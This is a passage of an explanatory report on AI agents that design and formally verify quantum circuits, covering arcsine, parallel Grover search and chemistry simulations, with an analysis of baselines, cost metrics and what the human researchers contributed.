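Looking up the coefficients and adding A to the output took 1,348 of the 4,152 T gates in the kickmix version. The table of coefficients is fixed, so each coefficient bit is a fixed function of the nine bits of s. Any such function can take the form of products combined by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One coefficient bit might be:

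**f = s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅**

Each product of two bits is an AND, which takes four T gates. XOR takes none, because the circuit can do it with CNOT gates. The kickmix version computes some products that many coefficient bits share, then combines them with other products to produce each coefficient bit.

In Lean, the agents found a way to write the products into a phase instead. For most of the coefficient bits, the new circuit starts with a qubit at 0 and takes it through three steps:

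**|0⟩ → (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → (|0⟩ + (−1)ᶠ|1⟩)/√2 → |f⟩**

A Hadamard gate first puts the qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. A series of T gates and inverse T gates then shifts the relative phase of these two branches, with each T gate adding an eighth of a turn and each inverse T gate subtracting an eighth. The shifts add up to half a turn if f is 1 and cancel out if f is 0. A final Hadamard gate makes the branches interfere, so the qubit ends up holding the value of f.

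A block of this kind that combines r products takes 2r + 2 T gates, compared with 4r for separate AND operations. Combining two products takes 6 T gates instead of 8, and combining seven, the most in any block, takes 16 instead of 28. Each block leaves a sign that depends on s, which the circuit cancels with gates that do not add to the T count.

The final circuit has 41 of these blocks, which use 594 T gates in total. The blocks made it possible to remove 262 AND operations that had taken 1,048 T gates, for a net saving of 454. That brought the lookup-and-add stage down to 894 T gates and the whole circuit to 3,698. Part of the saving came from using space better. The blocks need no working qubits of their own, so the circuit can delay looking up more of B and C until it has finished with A, and the adder for A has more spare qubits.

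Kickmix cannot express these blocks because the qubit is in a superposition between the two Hadamard gates. But each block involves only two branches, so someone could probably have written a special simulator to test it. Lean's advantage was that the agents could use any gate in the library as long as they could prove that the circuit worked, so nobody had to know in advance which extra operations would be useful.

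### Other AI searches for quantum circuits in autumn 2026

Several other groups used AI agents to search for better quantum circuits that autumn, mostly relying on automated evaluators.

Gu and colleagues used an evolutionary search. Their project reduced both the Toffoli count and the number of qubits on seven of its eight tasks. Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked from a plain-language description of each task. Anthropic reported that some of the designs improved on the best published circuits by a factor of ten or more.

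According to a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, Claude Mythos 5 wrote the circuits in Python. The score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits in use. As in kickmix testing, the evaluator followed a string of bits and a sign through each circuit. The search for one of the tasks, adding points on an elliptic curve, ran for about 53 hours. People wrote the initial instructions and occasionally asked the model to try a wider range of ideas.

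Some tasks allowed a small number of failures. Gu and colleagues explain that this can save resources, because a circuit may be able to leave out parts needed only for rare inputs. The arcsine specification allowed no failures.

On the eighth task, the search found a new way to calculate inverses in modular arithmetic. The inverse of 3 modulo 7, for example, is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. An existing algorithm called divsteps finds inverses through a series of steps that depend on earlier choices. A reversible circuit normally has to store each choice to undo the calculation later. The new design saves space by computing some of the choices from the numbers the circuit still has and storing only those that would take too many gates to recover. Gu and colleagues report that this makes divsteps practical for reversible circuits and gives a much better trade-off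 between Toffoli gates and qubits.

Khattar and colleagues, who work at Google Quantum AI, set up a public competition with $150,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Five of the six also co-wrote the arcsine paper. They chose three subroutines that take up much of the cost of larger algorithms and that kickmix can express:

| Subroutine | Used for | Tests |
|---|---|---|
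| Changing a phase by an amount proportional to 1/√x | electrical forces between particles | all 3,133,452 values of x, 64 times each |
| Decoding a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code | an optimization problem | 102,400 random inputs |
| Looking up rotation angles | energies of molecules | every entry in the table, 64 times each |

For each one, they provided a reference circuit for contestants to improve on. The circuit for 1/√x uses 260 qubits and 7,735 Toffoli gates, and the one for decoding uses 1,893 qubits and about 5.7 million Toffoli gates. Khattar and colleagues found significant improvements with their own AI agents but are keeping the solutions secret until the competition ends. They published hashes of the solutions, which will let others confirm that they have not changed.

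The competition follows the example of ECDSA.Fail, in which over 100 participants, most without a background in quantum computing, used AI coding agents to cut the number of Toffoli gates by roughly half. The organizers could accept circuits from strangers because the tests took only seconds.

Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, chose three problems whose solutions a computer can check exactly and quickly: finding a better way to represent electrons with qubits, arranging a Hamiltonian on a device, and building a given quantum operation from simpler gates. The agents reduced the quantity they were minimizing by up to 73% at the largest sizes tested, and they did better than a leading optimization program at representing electrons. Each agent submitted a program with notes explaining its ideas, and later agents built on both.

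A 73% reduction is about 3.7-fold, but it can't be compared directly with the 290-fold reduction for arcsine because the two figures measure different quantities on different problems. The approach is limited to problems with an exact and efficient check, but for those an agent gets a definite answer without having to write a proof.

Other researchers have also combined numerical tests with formal proof. In *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, Sharma and Lau (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon to improve circuits for pricing financial contracts. A program scored the circuits gate by gate. Gemini agents optimized several of the circuits and adapted their proof scripts.

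### When testing is enough

Testing works well for a circuit of fixed size that an ordinary computer can run, especially if the computer can try every input. Testing every input is as conclusive as a proof, provided the testing software is correct. This is possible for 1/√x in the Kaggle competition, where the verifier runs the circuit 64 times on each of the 3.1 million inputs and rejects it if any run fails.

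A random sample may be enough if occasional failures do little harm. In the decoding problem, the quantum computer proposes solutions and an ordinary computer checks each one. A decoding failure may mean that the quantum computer has to run again, but it cannot cause anyone to accept a wrong solution. The competition therefore allows some failures and multiplies a circuit's score, where lower is better, by a factor that accounts for the extra runs. The factor is about 1.19 for a circuit that passes all 102,400 tests, because the tests cannot rule out a small failure rate. It would be 1.94 if the tests could only show that the failure rate was below 1%. A fusion simulation has no similar check on its final answer, so a rare mistake might go unnoticed.

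Tests are less useful when only part of an algorithm fits within kickmix. In the competition's chemistry problem, the verifier can test the circuits that look up rotation angles, but not the whole energy calculation. Khattar and colleagues use formulas to estimate the resources needed for the parts they can't test. This keeps the score realistic, but contestants cannot redesign those parts. In the Lean version of the cytochrome P450 problem, agents could change the whole circuit because the proof covered all of it.

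No finite number of tests can establish a claim about every problem size, such as the limit on query rounds in parallel search. Costs can also change unpredictably with size. Suresh and colleagues calculated whether it was better to split a large multiplication first into two parts or three. The better choice was two for 60-bit numbers, three for 61 to 63 bits, two for 64, three for 65 and two for 66.

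Shirobokov and colleagues recommend combining tests with proofs where a computer can run the circuits, and consider proofs essential for general algorithms on hundreds or thousands of qubits. In a combined search, agents can use tests to discard bad ideas quickly and write proofs only for the designs worth keeping. A search that starts with kickmix can move to Lean later, since Lean can express every kickmix circuit.

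## Combined and new ideas in parallel quantum search

Parallel search extends Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, which finds a marked item in an unsorted list of N items. Grover's algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to √N, while an ordinary computer needs about N/2 on average. A query is one use of the oracle, a subroutine that checks whether an item is marked. In the project's version, k of the items are marked and the computer can make m queries at once. The agents worked on two tasks, finding any one marked item and finding all k.

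### How Grover search works

The search starts with an equal superposition of all positions in the list and then repeats two operations. The oracle flips the sign of every marked item's amplitude. A reflection then replaces each amplitude a with 2A − a, where A is the average amplitude.

With four items, one of them marked, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The oracle changes the marked one to −1/2, which makes the average 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about this average turns each 1/2 into 0 and the −1/2 into 1, so a measurement is certain to find the marked item after one query.

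Longer lists take more repetitions. After j of them, the probability of finding a marked item is:

**sin²((2j + 1)θ), where sin²θ = k/N**

Each repetition turns the state through an angle of 2θ, and the search should stop when the total is close to a quarter turn. For a long list, this takes about (π/4)√(N/k) queries. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (Boyer, Brassard and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which finding one marked item among 1,048,576 takes 804 queries. If the list has four marked items instead, the same 804 queries turn the state much too far, and the chance of success is less than one in a million. The project's specification avoids this problem by giving the program the number of marked items.

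### Counting rounds of queries

The oracle is a black box. The specification doesn't define what makes an item marked, so the oracle has no particular circuit whose T gates Lean could count. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore count only rounds of up to m simultaneous queries.

The program must always answer correctly, but it may try again after an unsuccessful attempt, so its score is the average number of rounds it uses.

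The researchers let m and k each take the 11 powers of two from 1 to 1,024, which gives 121 settings. They express each result as a fraction of a reference value, and lower is better. For finding any marked item, the reference is (π/4)√(N/(mk)) rounds.

### Better averages with one query at a time

The last queries of a Grover search add little because the probability of success rises very slowly near 100%. Boyer and colleagues found that stopping early, measuring, and starting again after a failure takes fewer queries on average. In their example, stopping after 596 queries succeeds 84% of the time, so the search takes an average of 706 queries, including restarts.

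*Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 1999) proves that the algorithm gives the highest possible probability of success after a given number of queries. This doesn't rule out a lower average number of queries, and Zalka also noted that stopping early saves about 12%.

*Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification* (Fang and Heunen, 2026) describes a way to avoid starting again. The method turns the state only halfway, to the point where a measurement would find a marked item half the time and each repetition raises the probability of success fastest. From then on, the program makes a weak check after each repetition. The check rarely gives a "yes", but a "yes" is always right and ends the search. A "no" moves the state back slightly, and one more repetition restores it to the halfway point.

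In the example with one marked item, getting halfway takes 402 queries. Each weak check then has about a 1 in 256 chance of success, so the wait averages 256 queries:

| Strategy | Average queries | Fraction of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Run to the end | 804 | 1 |
| Stop early and restart | 706 | 0.879 |
| Check weakly from halfway | 658 | 0.818 |

In general, the fraction for the weakly measured loop is 1/2 + 1/π. The 1/2 accounts for getting halfway, and the 1/π is the average wait.

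For a single marked item, Zalka showed that the best way to use m simultaneous queries is to split the list into m blocks and search each one separately. This divides the number of rounds by only √m, so making four queries at a time halves the number of rounds. Running a weakly measured loop in each block keeps the fraction at 0.818.

### Recombinations and new mechanisms

Shirobokov and colleagues divide the agents' ideas into automatic recombinations and new coherent mechanisms. A recombination uses ordinary program logic to connect published quantum subroutines in a new way, without changing the subroutines. A new coherent mechanism changes what happens to the quantum state during a search or how the program measures that state.

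One combination of known methods helps find all the marked items when there are at least roughly as many of them as simultaneous queries. Each of m registers runs its own weakly measured loop over the whole list. When a check in one register succeeds, the program records the item, excludes it from the other registers' searches, and restarts only the successful register, so the others keep their progress. Only the rule for when to restart is new, since weakly measured loops and crossing off found items were both known.

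The agents' method for finding any marked item uses a new coherent mechanism, which links the registers during the search.

### Finding any marked item

Splitting the list works less well when the list has several marked items. Some blocks may have none and others two or three, and a block with more marked items turns faster, so no single stopping time suits every block. *Generalized Quantum Search with Parallelism* (Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, 2000) gives the best published method for these settings. The method runs m independent searches over the whole list, stops them all early, and starts again if every one fails. Its fraction rises from 0.942 for two simultaneous queries to 0.997 for 1,024.

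Independent searches waste effort in two ways. For 1,024 searches stopped at the best moment, their formula gives about a 28% chance that all of them fail and the work is lost, and about a 36% chance that two or more succeed when one would have been enough.

The agents' circuit treats the m registers as one large search over combinations of m positions, one from each register. A round of queries reverses a combination's sign once for each marked item it contains, so the sign changes only if that number is odd. Combinations with an odd number of marked items therefore act as the marked items of a single Grover search.

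In a long list, almost all of the odd combinations contain exactly one marked item, and they make up a fraction of about mk/N of all combinations. In an ordinary search the marked fraction is k/N. Replacing k/N with mk/N in the cost of the weakly measured loop gives:

**0.818 × (π/4)√(N/(mk)) rounds**

This is 0.818 times the reference for every m and k. When a weak check succeeds, at least one register must hold a marked item, and one more round of queries can show which register it is.

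The agents' circuits matched the best published methods in the 21 settings where m or k is 1 and did better in the other 100. The gain is 0.942/0.818 = 1.15× for two simultaneous queries and 0.997/0.818 = 1.22× for 1,024. For a list of about a trillion items (2⁴⁰) with 1,024 marked and 1,024 queries at a time, the formulas give about 802 rounds for independent searches and 658 for the linked search.

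### Finding all the marked items

For this task, the reference cost assumes that the program finds the marked items one after another:

**(π/4)√(N/m) × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√k)**

The search for the last remaining item takes the longest, so its term, 1, is the largest. For 1,024 items, the terms add up to about 63. A method that finds many items at once can therefore take a small fraction of the reference time.

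The best published methods differ between settings:

| Setting | Best published method | Fraction of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| one marked item | weakly measured loop, in blocks if m is at least 2 | 0.818 |
| several marked items, one query at a time | stop early, restart, cross off found items | 0.879 |
| several marked items, several queries at a time | random blocks | 0.060 to 0.955 |

The random-block method comes from *Quantum search for multiple items using parallel queries* (Grover and Radhakrishnan, 2004). It assigns the list's positions to m blocks at random and searches the blocks at the same time. The number of marked items in a block is unknown, so the method assumes a maximum, such as three, and runs a search designed for three marked items, then a search for two, then a search for a single item.

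Suppose a block has two target items. The search designed for three finds one of them with a probability of about 92%. If it fails, the next search, designed for two, is certain to succeed. If it succeeds, one target is left, and the program finds it no later than the last search. Counting down in this way finds every target in any block that has no more than the assumed maximum.

The weakness is that the marked items are spread unevenly across the blocks. With 1,024 marked items and 1,024 blocks, about 37% of the blocks would have none, and the fullest blocks would determine how many searches are needed in every block.

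The agents' strongest method avoids blocks altogether. It works when k is no larger than m, and it searches over sets of m candidates instead of single items:

1. **Prepare the sets.** The circuit creates an equal superposition of all sets of m different positions. In a long list, nearly all of these sets contain no marked items.
2. **Query a whole set.** One round of m queries reverses the sign of a set if it contains an odd number of marked items that the program hasn't found yet. The circuit can cancel the effect of items it has already found without using a query.
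3. **Reflect.** A fixed operation mixes the amplitudes of different sets according to how much they overlap. It doesn't depend on which items are marked, so it takes no queries.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3.** The state shifts from sets with no remaining targets toward sets that contain all of them.
5. **Record the results.** One more round of queries identifies the marked items in the set. If any are missing, the program tries again or searches for the rest.

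Suppose m is 4 and items 3 and 7 are the only targets. The set {3, 5, 8, 9} contains one target, so its sign changes. The set {1, 2, 5, 8} contains no targets and {3, 7, 8, 9} contains both, so their signs stay the same. Because the sign alone can't distinguish the worst sets from the best, the reflection has to account for overlaps between sets. A Johnson graph describes these overlaps by joining two sets if they differ by one member, and Shirobokov and colleagues call the method a collective Johnson walk.

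The agents' circuits for finding every item have fractions from 0.024 to 0.818 across all the settings. They improved on the best published method in all 110 settings with at least two marked items, by up to 2.57×.

### How much of the gain is new

Lean can't establish that the agents' methods are new. For most settings, the researchers compared the agents' circuits with methods that each came from a single earlier paper. The exception was search for one marked item, where they combined Zalka's blocks with the weakly measured loop. In the other settings, an easy but unpublished combination of earlier methods could count as a gain.

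A clear example is finding several items with one query at a time. The published fraction is 0.879 because the published method stops early and restarts for each item. Using a weakly measured loop for each item would lower the fraction to 0.818, a 1.07× improvement, without any new quantum mechanism. Fang and Heunen's paper dates from September 2026, so other researchers had about two months to try this.

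The case for novelty is stronger for the 1.22× gain in finding any item. Linking the registers turns the problem into a single search, so it would also have worked with the older method of stopping early, at a fraction of 0.879. The link therefore gives a gain of 0.997/0.879 = 1.13×, and the weakly measured loop contributes the remaining 1.07×. On a logarithmic scale, nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from the link, which is the agents' new mechanism. For two simultaneous queries, the link and the loop contribute about equally.

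The 2.57× gain is harder to divide among the mechanisms, because they interact and Shirobokov and colleagues report only the combined effect. The baseline is also partly their own work. Grover and Radhakrishnan allowed the search to fail up to a quarter of the time and gave its complexity only up to an unspecified constant factor. Shirobokov and colleagues had to turn this into an exact method with a definite complexity, and a better version of that method might have reduced the gain.

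Not every part of the Johnson walk is new either. In *Optimal parallel quantum query algorithms* (2013), Jeffery, Magniez and de Wolf used Johnson graphs with simultaneous queries to look for two equal entries in a list. Their algorithm makes queries whenever it changes the members of a set. In the agents' circuit, the graph-based step makes no queries, and all the information about the targets comes from the sign, which depends on whether the count is odd or even.

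The comparison also favors the agents' circuits because the score doesn't account for the hardware they need. The independent searches and random blocks could run on m separate quantum computers, while the linked search and the Johnson walk need one machine that can keep all m registers entangled. Gingrich and colleagues pointed out that stopping early shortens the time for which a computer has to preserve a superposition. A weakly measured loop has to preserve it until a check succeeds, with no fixed maximum time.

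The agents lowered the constant in front of √N, but none of the new methods changes how the number of rounds grows with the length of the list. Earlier proofs show that any quantum search needs a number of rounds at least proportional to √N when m and k are fixed, so a list four times as long still takes about twice as many rounds. A constant below 0.818 may be possible, since Fang and Heunen proved that limit only for methods that keep returning to the same checkpoint.

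The Johnson walk might improve the scaling in m, though Shirobokov and colleagues don't claim this. Grover and Radhakrishnan proved that finding all k items takes at least on the order of √(N/m) rounds when k is no larger than m. For much of that range, the number of rounds they proved sufficient for their own algorithm exceeds this limit by a factor that grows slowly with m. One pass of the walk takes fewer than √(N/m) rounds. Showing that the full algorithm matches the limit would require a proof that retries add few rounds for every m, and the Lean proofs cover only the 121 settings up to 1,024.

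## What the reported savings are measured against

A reduction factor compares the number of T gates in two circuits, and Lean proves the exact count only for the agents' circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues took the earlier count from tables and formulas in previous papers, which they sometimes updated. Someone who reruns the verifier can confirm that the cytochrome P450 circuit needs 436,509,499,221 T gates, but not that the best earlier design needs 2.49 times as many.

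The choice of baseline makes a large difference:

| Problem | Year of published estimate | Published cost | Baseline used | Reduction from published cost | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | 2018 | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | the same | 290× | 290× |
| Fusion stopping power | 2024 | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | the same | 11.8× | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry | 2026 | 6.77 × 10¹⁵ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 11.2× | 8.22× |
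| Cytochrome P450 | 2025 | 2.26 × 10¹² | 1.09 × 10¹² | 5.2× | 2.49× |

The lead authors of the fusion and P450 estimates, Nicholas Rubin and Guang Hao Low, also co-wrote the Google paper.

### Updated baselines for the two chemistry problems

The researchers halved the published P450 cost before comparing it with the agents' result:

| Version | Qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
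| Published estimate, ground state only | 1,150 | 1.96 × 10⁹ | 2.26 × 10¹² |
| Extended to the whole energy window | 1,150 | 1.98 × 10⁹ | 2.28 × 10¹² |
| Energies corrected and rotation angles shortened | 1,052 | 1.87 × 10⁹ | 1.97 × 10¹² |
| Newer ways of reusing qubits | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| Agents' circuit | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

The correction fixed an inconsistency in the published estimate, which had taken the difference between energies of two slightly different Hamiltonians. The resulting energy gap was about 0.6 hartree too large, so the estimate included about 5% more walk steps than necessary. The researchers also stored each rotation angle in 13 bits instead of 15. The largest saving came from compilation methods published in 2026, which more than halved the number of qubits but needed more T gates.

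Without these updates, the paper could have reported a 5.2-fold reduction for the same final circuit. On a logarithmic scale, the updates account for a little under half of that reduction.

A small part of the remaining 2.49× reduction comes from using a tighter upper limit on the molecule's ground-state energy, taken from a more detailed classical calculation. The number of walk steps depends on this limit, and the tighter one saves about 3% of them. If the baseline used the same limit, the reduction would be about 2.4×.

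The photochemistry estimate published in February 2026 allowed for 12.1 million walk steps. In August, two of its authors proved a tighter limit on the number of steps the method needs. They did not apply it to this molecule, but Shirobokov and colleagues did, which cut the number to 8.9 million. This lowered the baseline by 26% without changing the walk step.

Holding the published circuit to the agents' stricter error limit would barely change the comparison, because the number of steps in such a long simulation hardly depends on the error limit.

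### Two published estimates for fusion

The 2024 fusion study gave estimates for two methods, and the researchers used the lower one as their baseline. The higher estimate was for a product formula, which approximates the system's evolution by applying different parts of the Hamiltonian in turn for short periods. This method would take 1.40 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates on 6,170 qubits for all 500 runs. Against that estimate, the agents' circuit would have a 150-fold advantage instead of an 11.8-fold one.

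Shirobokov and colleagues describe no later improvements to the fusion baseline, so a specialist might be able to lower it with newer methods. The published circuit applies the electrical forces using the particles' momenta. A fairly obvious change is to use their positions instead, as the photochemistry baseline does. This halves how much each pair of particles adds to λ, but the researchers found that the extra gates in each walk step cancel the saving. The large gain came from combining positions with the rule that at most two electrons can occupy the same point.

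### The arcsine baseline

The complete 2018 arcsine circuit would need more gates and qubits than the baseline figure includes. Shirobokov and colleagues counted only its two largest parts, the polynomial and the square root. They left out the gates that choose between these parts and combine their results, along with some qubits that the circuit needs throughout. The published circuit also has a maximum error of about 10⁻⁶, eight times what the specification allowed. The agents' advantage would be larger than 290-fold if it were measured against a complete circuit with the required accuracy.

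But a designer could now build the old circuit with far fewer Toffoli gates. The square root uses 75,536 of its 110,144 Toffoli gates. In October 2026, Khattar and colleagues published a reference circuit for 1/√x that uses 7,735 Toffoli gates and 260 qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues estimate that using this circuit could reduce the baseline's resource use by up to a factor of three, which would leave a gain of roughly 100×.

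A simple substitution gives a similar answer. The polynomial takes 34,608 Toffoli gates and the square root 7,735, for a total of 42,343, or 169,372 T gates. With 260 qubits, the spacetime volume (T gates times qubits) is about 44 million, 119 times that of the agents' circuit. Even if the square root took no gates, the polynomial would still have 52 times the volume of the agents' circuit, so bringing the factor much below 50 would require improving the polynomial too.

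The researchers considered a more recent method, quantum CORDIC, which calculates arcsine using repeated shifts and additions. When they ran its published code, they found a maximum error of 0.009, more than 70,000 times the permitted error. AI agents had also designed circuits for a related function, arcsin(c/x), but only for a restricted range of inputs.

Large gains over published arithmetic circuits may be fairly common, since Gu and colleagues found them on most of their tasks. The gain for a subroutine is also a poor guide to the gain for a whole algorithm. If arcsine accounted for half of an algorithm's T gates, the agents' circuit would remove about 99% of that half, but the whole algorithm would still need about half as many T gates as before.

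### How well Q·T reflects a machine's cost

The 290-fold reduction in the arcsine result is in Q·T, which combines running time with the number of qubits. The T count, which determines the running time on the kind of machine the researchers assume, fell by a factor of 119, and the number of qubits fell by a factor of 2.45. But a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), described the whole 290-fold reduction as a speedup.

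That machine is a flat grid of physical qubits protected by an error-correcting method called the surface code. Q·T suits it because every logical qubit takes up space on the grid for the whole run.

The measure works less well for machines that can apply many T gates at once. Their running time depends more on T depth, the number of T-gate layers that must run one after another. Eight T gates on separate qubits have a T depth of 1 if they can all run at once, or 8 if each must wait for the one before. Running more gates at once also requires more space to prepare magic states, and Q does not include that space.

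Other designs store idle qubits using fewer resources. Some use error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones, and others connect distant parts of the machine. On these machines, a qubit that only holds data may require fewer resources than one in active use, but both count equally toward Q.

Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines, so a designer might want to give them more weight. One way to do this is to count Q twice, as Q²·T:

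| Simulation | Reduction in qubits | Reduction in T gates | Reduction in Q·T | Reduction in Q²·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion stopping power | 1.30× | 9.0× | 11.8× | 15.4× |
| Photochemistry | 1.03× | 8.0× | 8.22× | 8.4× |
| Cytochrome P450 | 1.44× | 1.7× | 2.49× | 3.6× |

All three circuits improve on their baselines under any weighting, but by different amounts. The photochemistry circuit uses 6,033 logical qubits, only 165 fewer than its baseline's 6,198. It would run about eight times faster than the baseline on a machine large enough for both, but both need more than 6,000 logical qubits.

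The agents had little room to reduce the number of qubits. The specification requires 5,616 qubits to store the particles' positions, so even a circuit with no workspace would reduce the baseline's qubit count by a factor of only 1.10. Fitting the problem on a much smaller machine would require a different way of representing the molecule.

The argument about weighting doesn't cover T depth, which the paper's resource counts leave out. A circuit with fewer T gates could have a greater T depth if more of them had to run in sequence.

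The baseline also depends on the measure. The researchers adjusted the P450 baseline to minimize Q·T, which gave it 15% more T gates than the published version. The adjusted baseline has 1.7 times as many T gates as the agents' circuit, while the published one has only 1.5 times as many. A baseline designed to minimize T gates might narrow the gap further.

### The gap to projected hardware

In a 2025 paper that Shirobokov and colleagues cite, John Preskill projected that early error-corrected machines would perform about a million operations. The new P450 circuit has 1.31 billion T gates, about 1,300 times Preskill's figure. The fusion and photochemistry circuits each have about 100 billion, or 100,000 times his figure. Reducing either of those two to a million through better algorithms alone would take more than five further reductions as large as the eightfold one in photochemistry.

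The arcsine circuit has 3,698 T gates, so it would fit easily within a million operations. But it is only a subroutine, and a useful algorithm would need many other operations.

Shirobokov and colleagues also compare the simulations with two more advanced classes of machine. They drew on several published estimates to give a range for the largest circuit each class could run:

| Machine or circuit | Logical qubits | T gates |
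|---|---|---|
| **Medium-term machine** | 500 to 2,000 | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ |
| P450 baseline | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ |
| P450, new circuit | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ |
| **Application-scale machine** | 5,000 to 20,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Fusion baseline | 5,650 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ |
| Fusion, new circuit | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ |
| Photochemistry baseline | 6,198 | 8.04 × 10¹¹ |
| Photochemistry, new circuit | 6,033 | 1.00 × 10¹¹ |

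The fusion and photochemistry baselines have too many T gates even for the upper end of the application-scale range, while the new circuits fall within it. Both P450 circuits would fit on a machine at the upper end of the medium-term range, though the new one would leave more room. The classes are based on what a machine can do and don't indicate when one will be built.

The fusion figure is an average over runs of different lengths. The longest runs, which simulate ten atomic units of time, need about 1.9 × 10¹¹ T gates, nearly twice the average, and a machine has to be reliable enough to complete those too. Their gate count is still within the application-scale range, but closer to its upper end.

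To give a rough sense of the running times, suppose a machine could apply a million T gates a second. The actual rate would depend on the hardware.

| Calculation | Baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One P450 energy estimate | 38 minutes | 22 minutes |
| One femtosecond of photochemistry | 9 days | 28 hours |
| All 500 fusion runs | 15 years | 1.7 years |

At this rate, the new fusion circuit would shorten a 15-year calculation to under two years. The photochemistry calculation would still be very slow for longer processes, because the number of walk steps grows in proportion to the simulated time. Simulating 100 femtoseconds would take almost four months.

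### Work outside the reported costs

The photochemistry resource estimate excludes preparing the molecule's starting state and reading out the result. Shirobokov and colleagues follow the published estimate in excluding these steps, and they cite a study in which simulating the molecule's evolution took orders of magnitude more resources than preparing its state.

But preparation makes up a larger share of the total when the simulation needs fewer resources. If preparation added 1% to the resources needed for the baseline, it would add about 8% to those needed for the new circuit. The reduction for the whole calculation would be about 7.7×, not 8.22×.

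Reading out the result can require many runs because each run gives only one measurement. Estimating a probability near 50% to within about one percentage point takes around 2,500 runs if a researcher simply repeats the simulation. The baseline would need the same number of runs, so the reduction factor doesn't change, but the total running time is much longer than the figure for one run.

Q·T also leaves out calculating the photochemistry circuit's rotation angles on an ordinary computer, which nobody has done yet. The new circuit needs angles for a polynomial of degree 3.3 million, compared with 8.9 million for the baseline, so reducing the number of walk steps also makes this calculation easier.

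The P450 model in the specification may not need a quantum computer, since ordinary computers can now solve it using the density matrix renormalization group, a method that compresses the description of entangled electrons. Chemists would need a larger model to learn something new about the enzyme, and the 2.49-fold saving might not be the same for that model.

The case for using a quantum computer is stronger for the fusion problem. Shirobokov and colleagues write that no classical method for it is both efficient and systematically improvable. A method is systematically improvable if researchers can reliably make its answers more accurate by using more computing power. In photochemistry, approximate classical methods that treat the nuclei as ordinary particles have trouble with tunneling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it doesn't have the energy to cross.

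### Outside responses and newer baselines

Press coverage has mostly repeated Google's figures. 凤凰网 also reported Google's warning that the simulations may still need more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers can provide.

In their work on Shor's algorithm, Suresh and colleagues worry more generally that AI systems may produce correct results faster than researchers can explain and absorb them. This affects baselines too, because specialists have to understand a new circuit before they can adapt its ideas to another problem. Rechecking the Google circuits in Lean doesn't show which parts would work for other problems.

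The competition that Khattar and colleagues launched could soon provide stronger baselines, including their own unpublished solutions. One of its tasks involves the lookup tables and rotations in the same type of circuit as the P450 baseline. Most of the T-gate savings in the agents' P450 circuit come from avoiding the lookup tables for rotation angles, so better tables could reduce its advantage.

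## What the human experts contributed

The agents designed the circuits behind these savings and proved that they work. Researchers decided what the agents should look for, wrote the rules for judging what they found, and later worked out how the best circuits achieve their savings. Shirobokov and colleagues describe this as a shift in effort from designing circuits and tracking resources by hand to specifying problems and interpreting results.

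### Before a search

The researchers picked five problems that had published algorithms to beat and for which Lean could calculate an algorithm's resource use. They also built the Lean library, which required settling some points that Feng and Ying's 2021 paper on quantum Hoare logic had left ambiguous. For example, one passage in the paper describes conditions on ordinary variables as formulas in first-order logic, a standard formal language. Some sequences of conditions used in proofs about loops would then have no limit that was also a first-order formula, so the researchers allowed any true-or-false property of the variables instead.

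The experts put most of their knowledge of physics and chemistry into the specifications. No specification describes a circuit design, but two of them allowed the agents' best ideas. The fusion specification requires correct results only for states that obey electron exchange symmetry, and the final circuit depends on this restriction. The parallel search specification lets all the registers become entangled, which both the linked search and the Johnson walk need.

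The fusion clause only describes how real electrons behave. A specialist might read it as a hint, but an agent still had to work out how to use that fact to make a circuit more efficient.

### During a search

The researchers set up the teams and helped close gaps in specifications. Their clearest other intervention was in the arcsine search, when they told the agents to move from tests to Lean. They expected a wider choice of gates to allow a more efficient circuit, but did not say which gates to use or where. They were right, and the agents themselves designed the interference blocks that followed.

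### After a search

A Lean proof establishes that a circuit works but doesn't show which of its many changes mattered, so the researchers had to work that out from the verified solutions. In the cytochrome P450 circuit, they traced over 95% of the reduction in T gates per walk step to a single idea. They also compared the agents' methods with earlier papers and found that several of the ideas had human precedents.

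### What "autonomous" means in this project

Shirobokov and colleagues call their large-scale runs "autonomous discovery". The agents had a free hand in designing circuits, but people made many of the other decisions:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which problem to solve and what counts as success | researchers |
| Which models, prompts and team structure to use | each researcher, for one team |
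| Which circuit designs to try | agents |
| Whether a submission meets the specification | the external verifier |
| How to close a gap in a specification | researchers and agent teams |
| When to move the arcsine search from tests to Lean | researchers |

According to Shirobokov and colleagues, researchers did not feed the agents expert knowledge or steer the research while it was underway, although the workflow allows both. Press accounts differ slightly. 凤凰网 reported, without giving an example, that researchers supervised the agents' progress. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* mentions only that scientists organized the teams and set the specifications. A sentence from the announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), does not specify whether researchers supervised the agents: "we used teams of Gemini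 4 agents to improve well-known quantum algorithms".

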